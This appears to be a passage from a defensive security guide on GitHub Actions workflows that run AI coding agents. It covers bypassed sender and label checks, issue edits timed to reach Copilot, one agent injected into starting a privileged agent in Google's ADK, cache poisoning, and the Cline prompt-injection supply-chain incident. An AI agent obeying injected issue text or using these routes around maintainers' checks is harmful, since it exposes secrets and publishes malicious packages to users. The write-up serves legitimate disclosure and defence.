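In the other failure, the sender really is the bot on the list. Wiz found several popular projects that let Dependabot, GitHub's own program for proposing dependency updates, start Claude Code Action. Under some conditions, an outsider can ask Dependabot to act on a pull request that the outsider prepared. GitHub then records Dependabot as the sender, and the check passes. The maintainers overlooked that letting Dependabot start the agent also lets the people who can direct Dependabot start it.

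OpenAI responded by adding a setting that allows bots individually and by removing Dependabot from the senders its action trusted. Anthropic changed its documentation to clarify that a bot on the list does not need write access. OpenAI's response changes how the software behaves, while Anthropic's depends on maintainers rereading the documentation for a setting they may have chosen long ago. Anthropic's reading of the setting is defensible, since it follows the literal meaning of allowing all bots, but many authors probably had only their own bots in mind.

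### A check that failed, and an example that others copied

Wiz's bypasses needed a relaxed setting, but RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, described one in *Poisoning Claude Code* that had worked against the default. The write-access check in Claude Code Action approved every sender with such a name.

The action had a second check, which queried GitHub to see whether the sender was a human user. It ran when someone started Claude by mentioning it in a comment or an issue, but not in the mode where the workflow supplies the prompt, which automatic triage uses. A stranger's app could therefore start a triage agent that was meant to accept only people with write access. Anthropic used such a workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depend on it.

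RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and four days later Anthropic applied the human check to both modes.

Updating the action fixed that flaw but not a second problem, which RyotaK reported on 17 January. Anthropic's official example of an issue triage workflow set allowed_non_write_users to an asterisk, with a comment correctly explaining that triage needs this setting when people without write access open issues. In its security documentation, Anthropic called the same setting a significant risk and advised using it only with very limited permissions, but someone who copied the example might not have read that page. Many repositories copied it, including one belonging to the coding tool Cline, where an attacker exploited a similar configuration on 17 February.

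The example limited the agent's token mainly to editing issues, but RyotaK objected that such a token can also edit issues maintainers wrote. Suppose the invented repository ran both of its agents this way. A stranger takes over the sorting agent through a new issue and obtains its token. When a maintainer later opens an issue and asks the fixing agent to work on it, the stranger changes the text before the agent reads it. The fixing agent's sender check passes, correctly, because a maintainer did start the run. The stranger can therefore instruct the more powerful fixing agent, even though only the sorting agent was open to strangers.

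Anthropic made a series of repairs between February and April, while researchers kept finding ways around them:

- It turned off the public summary of each run, through which an agent could reveal secrets.
- It removed secrets from the environment of the programs that Claude Code starts.
- It restricted a command that could send data to outside addresses.
- It made the action ignore issues and comments that someone edits after the run's trigger.

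RyotaK says version 1.0.94 of the action contains the fixes. The last fix closes the route from the sorting agent to the fixing agent, but the flaw Jha demonstrated in August shows that the cut-off for later text needed more work.

RyotaK still advises against allowed_non_write_users, even with few permissions, and cites around 50 separate reports to Anthropic of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. Those reports are a strong argument against relying on the permission system alone. They are a weaker argument against running an agent that holds nothing worth stealing, but Claude Code Action always holds at least a key for the model. A project that wants public triage can give the agent a key with a low spending limit and let a separate job apply labels from a fixed list. An attacker could then run up a small bill and mislabel some issues, a risk many maintainers would accept to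 have their backlog sorted.

### Choosing a trigger and a check

Projects differ on which triggers they allow. Astral, which makes developer tools for Python, bans many of the most dangerous ones. Cloud Posse's *Security Update* accepts pull_request_target for labelling pull requests, and otherwise only when all the code that runs comes from a trusted, protected branch. A ban is easier to check because a reviewer only has to look for the trigger's name. Under Cloud Posse's rule, someone has to trace where every step gets its code. For agents, the ban looks better because it is hard to be sure that an agent treats an outsider's files purely as data. The trigger's convenience seems worth keeping only for labelling with an ordinary script.

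| Choice | Reason to choose it | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| pull_request for outsiders' code | GitHub withholds secrets, so hostile code has little to take | An agent has no model key on fork pull requests |
| Approval for all outside contributors | One accepted correction no longer ends the wait | More clicks for maintainers, and no effect on issues, comments or pull_request_target |
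| pull_request_target for scripted labelling, allowed for one file | Outsiders' pull requests get labels without a maintainer's help | A later edit can add a checkout of the outsider's code |
| No pull_request_target at all | Easy to enforce with a policy and easy to verify | The project must find another way to label fork pull requests |
| workflow_run after a test without secrets | Keeps outsiders' code apart from the credentials | The second run may trust files that the outsider's code produced |
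| Issues or comments, with write access required | Only people who can already change the code start the agent | The agent may still read a stranger's text |
| Issues open to everyone, with the agent limited to suggesting labels | Strangers' reports get sorted at once | Strangers can spend model credit and cause wrong labels |
| Bots admitted by name | Dependency updates and other routine work reach the agent | Each name needs an owner and a list of the people who can direct the bot |
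| All bots admitted | No upkeep when the project adds a bot | Strangers can start the agent through apps of their own |

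## Labels, bots and assignments used as approval

A sender check determines in advance who may start an agent, but many maintainers would rather look at each issue or pull request before letting the agent work on it. GitHub's approval button covers only ordinary pull request runs from outsiders, so projects use labels, assignments and comments containing a set phrase as their own approval signals.

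### Why a label came to mean "yes"

Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside small virtual machines, turned to a label as approval in January 2021. Two of its automated checks worked only with pull_request_target. *GitHub actions security recommendations* (Hunt, 2021) followed GitHub's advice to start such checks by hand and proposed running them only after someone added the label "safe-to-test". The label could protect the project only if someone had read the code before adding it, and Hunt wrote that everyone would have to review pull requests as diligently as possible.

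Adding a label takes one click, everyone can see it, and a search finds every item that has it. Using labels as approval requires no extra software and also works for issues, where GitHub has no button for approving a run.

For a label to work as a maintainer's approval, three things must hold:

1. Only people the maintainers trust can apply it, whether by hand or through a program.
2. It refers to a fixed version of the content.
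3. It permits one run and then expires.

GitHub labels guarantee none of this. A label applies to the whole issue or pull request and stays until someone removes it, even if the text or code changes later.

### Who applied it

When someone adds a label, GitHub passes the workflow both the label's name and the account that added it. The fixing agent's workflow in the invented repository checks only the name. A second condition on the account would keep the 10 volunteers from triggering the workflow.

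The volunteers probably mean no harm, but one who joined after the maintainers wrote the rule could easily think the "agent-fix" label means that the issue looks suitable for the agent, not that someone has checked it for anything suspicious.

Assignments have the same weakness as labels. A workflow can start when someone assigns an issue, and triage members can assign any issue. Replacing the label with an assignment to a bot account would still let the same 14 people start the agent.

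Bots widen the group further, as the keyword app did. A maintainer could read the app's rule that turned "typo" into "agent-fix", but an AI agent that chooses labels has no such rule to read. GitHub's *LabelOps*, a guide to running agents from labels, suggests having agents label pull requests by the components they affect, using clues such as file paths. An outsider chooses which files to change and can therefore influence the label. This is harmless if the labels are used only for sorting. The guide also mentions a setting that limits which labels an agent may apply. If "agent-fix" is not on that list, a stranger who takes over the sorting agent still can't use it to apply that label.

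### What it was applied to

GitHub Security Lab, a GitHub team that looks for flaws in open-source software, described a workflow that built a website preview for pull requests labelled "preview". The workflow used pull_request_target and ran with a token that could write to the repository. The label was the only safeguard before it checked out an outsider's code and installed whatever packages that code listed.

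The workflow started when anyone added any label, and checked whether "preview" was among the labels. Suppose a maintainer reads a harmless change and adds "preview". The author then pushes hostile code. The push doesn't start the workflow, but when a volunteer later adds "docs" just to sort the pull request, "preview" is still there, so the workflow runs the new code.

Danjou (2026) explains in *Stop Using Labels to Control CI in GitHub Actions* that a GitHub workflow can trigger on label changes in general but not on one particular label. Danjou's company sells a merge queue, a tool that tests changes just before they merge, and the article is mostly about cost. In its example, three unrelated label edits trigger an hour-long test suite three times on identical code. When the job runs an agent, each extra run gives the agent another chance to read something that changed after the approval.

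If the workflow also runs on new pushes, the author can trigger it without waiting for a volunteer. Removing the label at every push helps, but the author can still push after the maintainer reads the code and before they apply the label. To prevent this, the approval must be tied to the specific commit the maintainer read.

Gates like the preview workflow depend on `pull_request_target`, so the default block due on 2 December 2026 will stop them in public repositories until a maintainer adds an exception. The block doesn't apply to private and internal repositories, where label gates will work as before. An exception restores the old label rule unchanged, so a good time to review the rule is before adding one.

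Issues are harder to protect than pull requests because they have no commit that an approval can refer to. The author can edit the title and body at any time, and other people can add comments. An agent action usually has to use timestamps to determine what the issue contained when the maintainer approved it.

### A cutoff that moved

Jha's August 2026 finding about Claude Code Action came from this kind of reconstruction. Version 1.0.185 of the action checked that whoever added the trigger label had write access, and it ignored comments posted or edited after the trigger. The permission check used the label event that had started the run. But to set the cutoff for comments, the action searched the issue's history and took the newest event with the same label name, whoever had caused it.

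| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The issue already contains a task that a maintainer wrote |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applies the "claude" label, which authorises the run |
| 10:02 | A triage member posts a comment containing a false release approval |
| 10:03 | The triage member removes the label and applies it again |

The comment came a minute after the maintainer's approval, so the run should have ignored it. But the action used 10:03 as its trigger time, so it treated the comment as older material and included it in the prompt. The same triage member could not have started the run directly, because the action rejected a direct attempt.

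The maintainer had asked Claude to copy the latest release approval into a file, and the comment supplied a false one. Claude copied it, committed the file and pushed the commit. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the comment contained no instructions for the model and Claude was doing what the maintainer had asked. When Jha reapplied a different label instead, the cutoff stayed at 10:01, which excluded the comment. The same happened when Jha made the code accept only label events from the maintainer's account.

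The attack works only if someone with the triage role acts before the job looks up the issue's history, and only if a comment can influence the task. The attacker has more time when the job waits in a queue.

Jha reported the flaw on 5 August and Anthropic validated it on 13 August. By 24 August Anthropic had not confirmed a fixed version, so a project that starts Claude with a label should get confirmation from Anthropic before relying on the cutoff. An extra sender check would not help, because a maintainer does start the run. Jha advises restricting who can apply the trigger label, but GitHub's triage role lets people apply any existing label, so a project would have to withdraw the role from people it doesn't trust with the agent's input, or choose another trigger. Jha also advises against letting later pipeline steps use the agent's commits before someone has reviewed them.

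### An issue that changed after assignment

GitHub's own coding agent had a related flaw a year earlier. In May 2025 GitHub previewed a feature that let users assign an issue to Copilot, which then wrote the code and opened a pull request. Assigning the issue counted as the maintainer's approval of the request in the issue.

The security researcher adnanthekhan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, describes how an outsider could abuse the ability to assign issues to Copilot. The outsider opens a sensible feature request and waits for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. In the seconds before Copilot reads the issue, the outsider adds hostile instructions to it, and afterwards restores the original text and deletes the revision. The maintainer could not have seen those instructions before assigning the issue, even by fetching its raw text from GitHub.

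In the demonstration, the altered issue made Copilot write a new workflow that exposed the project's secrets. GitHub required someone with write access to approve any run that Copilot started, but not a run of Copilot's workflow that someone else started. The outsider could start such a run by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. GitHub blocked this method within two days of the report on 21 May and fixed the timing flaw in July 2025. The article does not describe how the July fix works.

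Anyone who could open an issue could attempt the Copilot attack, while Jha's attack required the triage role. A maintainer who read carefully would not have prevented either attack, because the hostile text arrived after they had finished reading.

### A required check that never ran

Labels can also weaken required checks, which must pass before anyone can merge a pull request. Suppose a project makes an AI security review a required check but runs it only on pull requests labelled "ai-review". The maintainers may expect that nothing can merge without the review.

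Danjou points out that GitHub treats a required job as passed if a condition skipped it. The maintainers meant the label to request a review, but a pull request without it still meets the requirement, so its author can avoid the review by doing nothing.

If a filter on file paths keeps the whole workflow from starting, however, GitHub receives no result and the merge stays blocked. According to Danjou, projects usually get around this by adding a second workflow that always reports success, which satisfies the requirement without testing anything. Someone auditing a required check should therefore see whether the job ran on a recent pull request that had no label.

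### The GITHUB_TOKEN rule as an accidental gate

On GitHub, events made with the GITHUB_TOKEN generally don't start further workflows. This rule is meant to prevent loops, but it also acts as a gate. If a stranger takes over a low-powered agent that uses the GITHUB_TOKEN, that agent's labels and comments can't start a more powerful one. Because nobody had to set this gate up, it may well be missing from a list of the project's gates.

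Suppose the invented repository's sorting agent, which uses the GITHUB_TOKEN, starts adding the "agent-fix" label to issues about obvious typos. A maintainer notices that the fixing agent never responds, which looks like a bug. The usual remedy is to give the sorting agent an app's token or a personal access token, which is a key tied to a user account. This one-line change makes the automation work, but it may also let anyone who can open an issue start the fixing agent. A reviewer who watches only the fixing agent's workflow won't see the change, because it is in the sorting agent's file.

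The table shows what happens when "agent-fix" reaches an issue in different ways. The last column shows whether a write-access check, if the maintainers added one, would let the run continue.

| Who applies the label | Credential | Sender that GitHub records | Starts the fixing workflow? | Would pass a write-access check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Own account | The maintainer | Yes | Yes |
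| Triage volunteer | Own account | The volunteer | Yes | No |
| Sorting agent | GITHUB_TOKEN | GitHub's Actions bot | No | The check never runs |
| Sorting agent | App token | The app | Yes | Depends on how the check treats bots |
| Sorting agent | Personal token | The account that owns the token | Yes | Yes, if that account has write access |

A personal token is the riskiest choice here because it bypasses the GITHUB_TOKEN rule and can make the agent's actions look like those of a trusted person.

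Even when the bot keeps using its GITHUB_TOKEN, the label it applied stays on the issue. If the fixing workflow only checks whether "agent-fix" is present, it will start the next time a person adds any label. A nightly job that collects issues labelled "agent-fix" would also pick this one up, because that job runs on a schedule and doesn't need a label event to start it.

Maintainers often switch tokens only so that tests run on pull requests a bot created. They may no longer need to, because Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, reports that these pull requests can now run tests once someone approves them.

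### A trusted bot in Google's repository

The Agent Development Kit (ADK) is Google's toolkit for building AI agents. Its Python repository had a public-facing agent that sorted and commented on pull requests, and a more privileged agent that only trusted accounts could start, by writing a comment that began with that agent's name. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, noticed that the sorting agent used a personal token to comment from adk-bot, an ordinary user account that was a collaborator.

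A stranger who got adk-bot to post the right comment would get past two gates. The comment would start a workflow because it was not posted with a GITHUB_TOKEN, and it would pass the sender check because adk-bot was a collaborator. Lisichkin tried this in a laboratory copy of the set-up. The model ignored the injected request until Lisichkin presented it as part of the project's contribution process. The bot then posted the comment, which started the privileged agent.

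The token in the second run could not push code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit reviews, and the repository allowed workflows to approve pull requests. Lisichkin used these rights to forge a record in which a maintainer asked for an automated review and the bot approved a malicious change. Google reasoned that a maintainer would still have to merge the change, so it paid no bounty, but it hardened the repository. The merge was indeed a separate gate, but the forged record was meant to influence the maintainer who would make that decision.

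Meanwhile, the ADK team had added another pair of workflows with the same problem. One used adk-bot's token to analyse issues from outsiders. The other wrote a fix when a trusted account posted a set command, and had access to the same token and a Google Cloud key. An outsider's issue could lead the first agent to post that command and start the second. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June 2026 and by 2 July found that Google had removed the affected workflows, though adk-bot's token still had broad rights. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July and rated the impact as reduced because code goes through a further internal review before it enters the codebase.

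Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, published the case on 3 August as the first practical example of one agent attacking another in a production system. Pillar reports no successful criminal attack, but other people had already been testing injections on the sorting agent. The case is strong evidence that a sender check can't detect when a trusted account's agent is acting on instructions injected by a stranger.

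### Attackers who search for these gates

In 2026, an attacker ran an automated campaign called prt-scan against projects that used pull_request_target. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces six waves from 11 March to 3 April, with well over 500 malicious pull requests. One account opened more than 475 of them in 26 hours. Later waves used AI to adapt the malicious code to each project's programming language.

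One stage of the attack searched workflow files for label conditions and tried to add the required label to the attacker's own pull request. This usually failed because the stolen token lacked permission to add labels. A GITHUB_TOKEN with that permission could have added the label, but a rule prevents these tokens from starting further workflows.

Wiz analysed more than 450 attempts, of which fewer than 10% succeeded. Most of the victims were small hobby projects that lost only a short-lived token. But the attacker also stole some cloud credentials and compromised 106 versions of at least two packages on npm, the main JavaScript package index.

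Wiz says several larger projects escaped because of approval requirements for first-time contributors, limits on who could start workflows, and conditions on file paths. GitHub's approval setting does not make pull_request_target runs wait for approval, so the other two measures probably did more to protect secrets. The result is mildly encouraging for label gates, because a stranger had little chance of adding the label without a triage role or a bot that would add it for them.

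### The case for automating approval

Maintainers who automate approvals usually know they are giving up a manual step and have reasons for it. TanStack, which makes open-source JavaScript libraries, has a proposal dated 31 August 2026 that explains this trade-off in detail, *feat(ci): start AI review from label and approve waiting checks* (AlemTuzlak, 2026). At present, a maintainer has to approve the tests on a first-time contributor's pull request, then come back to look at the results. Under the proposal, a maintainer would add the label "ai-review" and an AI model would review the code. If the result was good, a bot would approve the waiting tests. A person would still decide whether to merge.

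The proposal has several safeguards:

- Only three named maintainers can start the review with the label, and both the workflow and the script check who added it.
- The bot never runs the contributor's code.
- A separate scan, written as ordinary code, blocks approval if the pull request changes a workflow file, adds a binary or contains certain suspicious download commands.
- The bot adds a "secure" label only after the model and the scan have both passed the change and GitHub has accepted the approval.
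- A second run requires a maintainer to remove "ai-review" and add it again.

The check on who added the label was introduced during review, after CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, found that an earlier version looked only at the label's name. Someone outside the list of maintainers could have caused the bot to approve runs. CodeRabbit still rated the revised proposal as high risk, citing the narrow scan and another manual route by which people outside the list could start a review.

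AlemTuzlak acknowledges that if the scan wrongly passes a bad pull request, its tests will start. That risk may be acceptable on GitHub's own machines, because those tests have access to little worth stealing. The bot's own credential is more worrying, because approving runs requires a personal token with broad repository rights, and the job that uses this token also has a model read a stranger's code. The design is safe only if the model can't reach the token or direct its use. The name "secure" could also mislead people, since the scan looks for a short list of known tricks and a hostile test file can do harm without using any of them.

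In the Copilot article, adnanthekhan had predicted that developers would tire of approving runs and automate the approval, perhaps with a superficial check by a language model. TanStack's proposal is more careful, particularly in using ordinary code for the final scan. But it changes the human decision from whether the code may run to whether the bot may decide that, and maintainers who adopt something like it should describe the gate in those terms.

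GitHub's LabelOps guide addresses the simpler problem of labels that outlive their purpose. It separates labels that describe an item from labels used as commands. For commands, GitHub's agentic workflows offer a trigger that removes the label as soon as the run starts, so someone must apply it again to start another run. This meets the condition that an approval works only once, and it requires no extra work from the maintainer. Workflow authors can turn removal off, but the guide recommends this only for labels that mark a lasting state. Removal does not limit who can apply the label next time or stop the content from changing before the agent reads it.

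GitHub has also added an approval step for the changes that agents make to issues. Since July 2026, in a public preview, an agent can suggest a label for a person to accept or decline. The agent rates its confidence in each change. By default, high-confidence changes take effect at once and the others wait for review. This would save the invented project's maintainers a lot of time, and it might catch an accidental error by the sorting agent. But GitHub (2026) describes these approvals as "a workflow convenience, not a security control". The agent supplies the rating, so a stranger who can get it to choose "agent-fix" may also be able to get it to report high confidence. An agent with permission to change issues can also skip the suggestion and apply the label directly.

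## Credentials and caches the agent inherits, with the Cline incident

An instruction that gets past a sender check or a label can do only what the agent's job allows. Maintainers usually judge this from the workflow file, which shows the secrets they passed to the agent and perhaps a few permissions. The job often has more access than the file shows. Some comes from an organisation setting that nobody has reviewed in years, and some from earlier steps in the same job or files shared with other workflows.

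### Six credentials an agent can inherit

| Credential | Current default | Convenience | Narrower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Read-only in most newer repositories, often read and write in older ones | Nobody has to work out which permissions a job needs | A read-only default, plus a permissions list in every workflow |
| Checkout credentials | The checkout step leaves the job's token on the runner until the job ends | Later steps can fetch and push without logging in | persist-credentials set to false |
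| Secrets in a reusable workflow | None, unless the caller passes them | "secrets: inherit" passes them all in one line | Each secret passed by name |
| Cloud login files | Google's login step writes a file that later steps can use | Every later tool is already logged in | Login in a separate job |
| App token | Claude Code Action obtains one if the workflow supplies no token | The agent's commits start tests | The GITHUB_TOKEN, or a token from an app with few permissions |
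| Personal token | A classic token works in every repository its owner can reach | One secret serves many repositories | A fine-grained token for one repository, or the GITHUB_TOKEN |

A repository's age doesn't reliably indicate what its GITHUB_TOKEN can do. When GitHub made read-only the default in 2023, it let new organisations inside an enterprise inherit the enterprise's setting. An organisation created this year can therefore start with a token that has write access if its enterprise predates the change and nobody has updated the setting.

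GitHub explains that a permissions list in the workflow file adjusts that default, first for the whole workflow and then for each job. Any permission missing from the list is set to none. A list also protects people who copy the file into an older project, where a workflow that its author tested with a read-only token may otherwise run with write access. The IT company ConSol recommends both a read-only default and an explicit, empty permissions list in each workflow. According to GitHub, an action can use the GITHUB_TOKEN even if the workflow never passes it, so leaving the token out of the agent step's inputs doesn't block access to it.

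The checkout step needs a token to fetch the project's code, and keeps it for later steps that push commits. Since version 6, it has stored the token in a temporary folder instead of the repository's folder. This makes it harder to publish the token by accident, but an agent with shell access may be able to read either folder. Google's login step also leaves a file, which may hold a long-lived key or the details needed to get short-lived ones, depending on how the project logs in. Anthropic removes secrets from the environment of the programs Claude Code starts, but this doesn't remove these files. If a maintainer moves the cloud login above the agent step so that the agent can run more tests, the agent gains cloud access without any change to its settings.

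A reusable workflow is one that other workflows can call. Setting `secrets: inherit` in the caller makes every secret the caller can access available to the reusable workflow. A job in the reusable workflow still receives a secret only if the workflow file refers to it, but anyone who can edit that file can choose which secrets the job receives from every repository that calls it this way. A maintainer can't tell from the caller's file which secrets the agent uses.

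App tokens are easy to miss in a review. If the workflow supplies no GitHub token, Claude Code Action proves the job's identity to an Anthropic service and receives a token for Anthropic's GitHub app, which can normally change code, issues and pull requests. GitHub notes that such a token's access depends only on the app's permissions. An agent can therefore change code even if the workflow's permissions list only allows reading it. The inventory should record the app's permissions beside the workflow's list.

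Personal tokens can let an attack spread from a minor repository to an important one. Houwing traces the March 2025 attack on the popular action tj-actions/changed-files to the earlier compromise of another action, which most likely exposed the personal token of the tj-actions bot. Some of these tokens are no longer necessary. For example, GitHub has announced that projects running its Copilot command-line program in a pipeline can now use the GITHUB_TOKEN instead. The old personal token still works until it expires or someone revokes it.

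### Shared caches as inherited trust

Narrowing all six credentials would still leave the cache. A workflow saves a folder, such as its downloaded dependencies, under a name called a key. A later run that uses the same key restores the folder instead of downloading its contents again. Projects often calculate the key from the file that lists their dependencies. A matching key shows that the list is unchanged, but not that the stored folder contains the listed dependencies.

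GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that runs share caches based on their branch or tag, regardless of workflow or job. An agent that sorts issues and a job that publishes releases may both run on the default branch and so share its caches. GitHub issues the cache credential separately from the GITHUB_TOKEN, and its proposal for new cache controls confirms that a workflow's permissions list does not affect this credential.

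That is why Khan's 2024 attack worked from a job with no secrets and a read-only token. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), Khan recalls having treated such jobs as false alarms, even when they ran a stranger's code. Khan, who also found the Copilot assignment flaw, proved that one such job could expose the deployment secrets for the websites of Angular, Google's web application framework. At the time, GitHub considered the cache behaviour intended.

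Angular had a related problem in December 2025. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular with GitHub*, Khan describes a side repository with a test workflow that only printed details about each pull request. The workflow had a read-only token and no secrets, but it ran on pull_request_target and inserted the pull request's branch name, which an outsider could choose, into a shell script. Khan used it to plant files in the cache. A scheduled job that updated dependencies then restored those files, which gave Khan the personal token of angular-robot, the team's bot account.

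That account had only the triage role in the main Angular repository, but Angular kept existing approvals when the bot updated its own pull requests. It cleared them for other people. Khan argued that an attacker could wait for a maintainer to approve one of the bot's pull requests and then replace its contents. He stole the token but did not carry out the later steps. Google disabled the workflow the day after the report and paid $31,337, accepting that the chain could have compromised Angular itself.

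Attackers have also exploited caches without an AI agent. In the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, Houwing writes, the project's release workflow restored a poisoned cache and built two malicious releases. The attackers uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked. In May 2026, an attacker compromised TanStack's releases by opening a pull request from a fork and poisoning the shared cache, according to InfoQ (2026).

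### What the new cache limits leave open

GitHub's June 2026 limit on cache writes covers only runs that outsiders can start. Runs started by several other triggers, including pushes, manual starts and schedules, keep write access regardless of who wrote the text they read. An agent that runs every night and reads the day's new issues can therefore still write to the cache, even though strangers wrote those issues.

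In the invented repository, the fixing agent starts on an issue event, so it can write to the release workflow's cache only if its workflow has opted out of the June default. If the maintainers added a nightly run so the agent could clear old issues, that run would have write access again, and the change would look like a new time setting.

Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, reported in September that maintainers can now limit a workflow or job's access to the cache. GitHub had proposed three settings, "write", "read" and "none", and suggested "none" for AI agents. It kept "write" as the default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so maintainers have to add the limit to each scheduled agent.

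Read-only cache access is the wrong choice for a release job. It prevents the job from spoiling files for other jobs, but the job can still restore files that another job has spoiled. OpenRewrite's *Find cache poisoning vulnerabilities* documents an automated check that flags caching in workflows that publish, and it suggests either disabling the cache or making it read-only. GitHub's guidance for CodeQL, its code scanner, is better on this point because it advises against using caches in release workflows at all. Releases are slower without a cache, but most projects can accept that because they release far less often than they run tests.

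### How Cline's limited token failed to contain the damage

Cline makes an AI coding tool that developers have installed more than five million times. It publishes extensions for code editors and a command-line program. On 21 December 2025 the company added a workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that the workflow used the setting that admits any GitHub user and that Claude could run shell commands. Khan's *Clinejection* adds that Claude could also edit files and fetch web pages.

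The GITHUB_TOKEN was carefully limited to reading code and editing issues. Because the workflow passed this token explicitly, the action did not obtain the broader app token. The job's only stored secret was the key for the model. With these credentials alone, a stranger who took over the agent could waste model credit and tamper with issues, but could not change the code or publish anything.

The triage workflow ran on the default branch, however, so it shared a cache with Cline's nightly release workflow, which held tokens for three publishing services. A hijacked agent could use its shell access to plant files in the cache, and those files could steal the tokens once the nightly workflow restored them.

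GitHub doesn't let a run overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage agent's token could not delete one. But GitHub discards the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, so an attacker could force out existing entries by filling the cache, then write replacements. GitHub used to clear the excess about once a day. On 20 November 2025 it started doing so immediately, which let an attacker evict and replace entries in one run. Cline added its agent a month later. Someone who assessed the release workflow in October and saw no later edits to it would have missed both changes.

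Cline also had a production release workflow, which did not use the cache and required a maintainer's approval. It failed to contain the risk because the nightly tokens could publish production releases too:

- The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension. Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions.
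- The npm package index can limit a token to one package, but Cline published nightly and production versions of its command-line program under the same package name.

Someone with the nightly npm token could therefore publish a production version from their own computer, bypassing the production workflow and the maintainer approval it required. The package index did not enforce that approval. Khan recommended separate publisher accounts and package names for nightly releases. With that separation, an attacker with a stolen nightly token could have published only to people who had chosen to install nightly versions.

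Cline had deliberately opened its triage agent to the public. The security gate that reopened protected the publishing tokens in the release workflow, which looked the same as before.

### The incident by date

The table shows what someone responsible for the repository could have noticed at each stage.

| Date | Event | Visible sign | Check that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent | An agent with a shell, open to anyone, and a release job that restores a cache from the same branch | An inventory that includes shared caches |
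| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately | A report on GitHub and an email | A named person who reads both, and an occasional test message |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in an unusual way | Public run logs in which the checkout step's clean-up failed without output | An alert for each failed release, and a written explanation of the cause |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the workflow and replaces credentials | A token page with no active tokens, while the exposed token still works | A test of the old token itself |
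| 10 February | Someone tells Khan they have working Cline credentials | Khan's warning to Cline | The same test again |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version | A version on npm without the usual signed build record | An alert for any version that lacks the record |

The January report was Cline's best opportunity to act. It came 11 days after the agent started running and 30 days before the first suspicious failures. Khan wrote to the address on Cline's trust page and tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, once by messaging the chief executive. Cline lost 39 days and later told Khan that its response time was "unacceptable". Even a company with good scanners can lose this much time if nobody reads its security reports.

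The failures between 31 January and 3 February would have been harder to interpret. Khan recognised them because a research tool Khan had published for testing caches leaves the same sign when it malfunctions. The nightly job also appeared to find its cached dependencies but did not get the files it expected. A maintainer without Khan's experience could have taken this for an ordinary broken build, especially if the next night's release worked. It would also have been hard to trace, because GitHub keeps no record of which run created a cache entry, according to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. Still, an unexplained failure in a job that holds publishing tokens is reason enough to replace them.

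Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of Khan publishing the flaw on 9 February. It also removed caching from the workflows that held release credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. Cline checked the result on npm's organisation-wide page, which showed no active tokens but did not include the exposed one. Cline therefore needed to test whether the exposed token still worked.

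The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had valid npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and on 11 February Cline replied that it had revoked everything and had audited every release since 21 December. All 41 npm versions matched the source code. The audit was good evidence that nobody had published a malicious version by then, but it could not show whether someone had stolen a token and was waiting to use it.

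### The unauthorised release

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am and revoked the correct token that day. StepSecurity, which monitors software packages, counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

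Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats each download as a compromised machine. That probably overstates the number of people affected, since automated builds and repeated installations also count as downloads. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were not part of the incident.

Cline describes the added software, OpenClaw, as benign. BeyondMachines objects that it runs as a permanent background service with broad access to the computer. Users had not agreed to that, so "benign" seems too generous, though the attacker could have used the same token to deliver something worse, such as software that steals passwords.

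The release was easy to distinguish from a normal one. BeyondMachines reports that it lacked the signed record that normally shows which pipeline built a package. According to Grith, StepSecurity's monitoring flagged it about 14 minutes after publication. If that is right, the bad version stayed up for more than seven and a half hours after the first alert. A project that relies on such monitoring needs someone available to receive alerts at any hour. Users who waited for a public advisory had less chance to react, since OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, dates from 19 February.

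Cline's pipeline now proves its identity to npm for each release, so it no longer needs a stored publishing token. In July GitHub said that removing long-lived credentials from pipelines was the single most useful step against such attacks. It also described an npm feature from May 2026 that holds a new version until someone approves it with a second form of authentication. With that feature on, the attacker could not have released version 2.3.0 using the stolen token alone.

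### What is known about the attacker's route

Cline and Khan agree on the configuration of the triage workflow, the shared cache, the failed revocation and the use of the exposed npm token. Khan also tested the injection in a copy of the repository, using a personal model key, and Claude followed the hostile instruction in every attempt. Khan did not test the rest of the attack chain on Cline, but the Angular case had shown that planted cache files could expose a later job's token.

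No one has published proof that the attacker used this route. The account has three gaps:

1. Khan thinks someone poisoned Cline's cache around the start of February, but calls it unclear whether they got in through the triage agent.
2. The failed nightly runs suggest tampering, but do not show that anyone took a token from them.
3. Khan presumes that the person who published version 2.3.0 had exploited the same flaw. They could also have received the token from someone else.

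Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done but does not trace the actual attacker's steps. Other accounts are less careful. Grith describes the cache poisoning and the theft as established events, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the unknown actor "exploited the same flaw".

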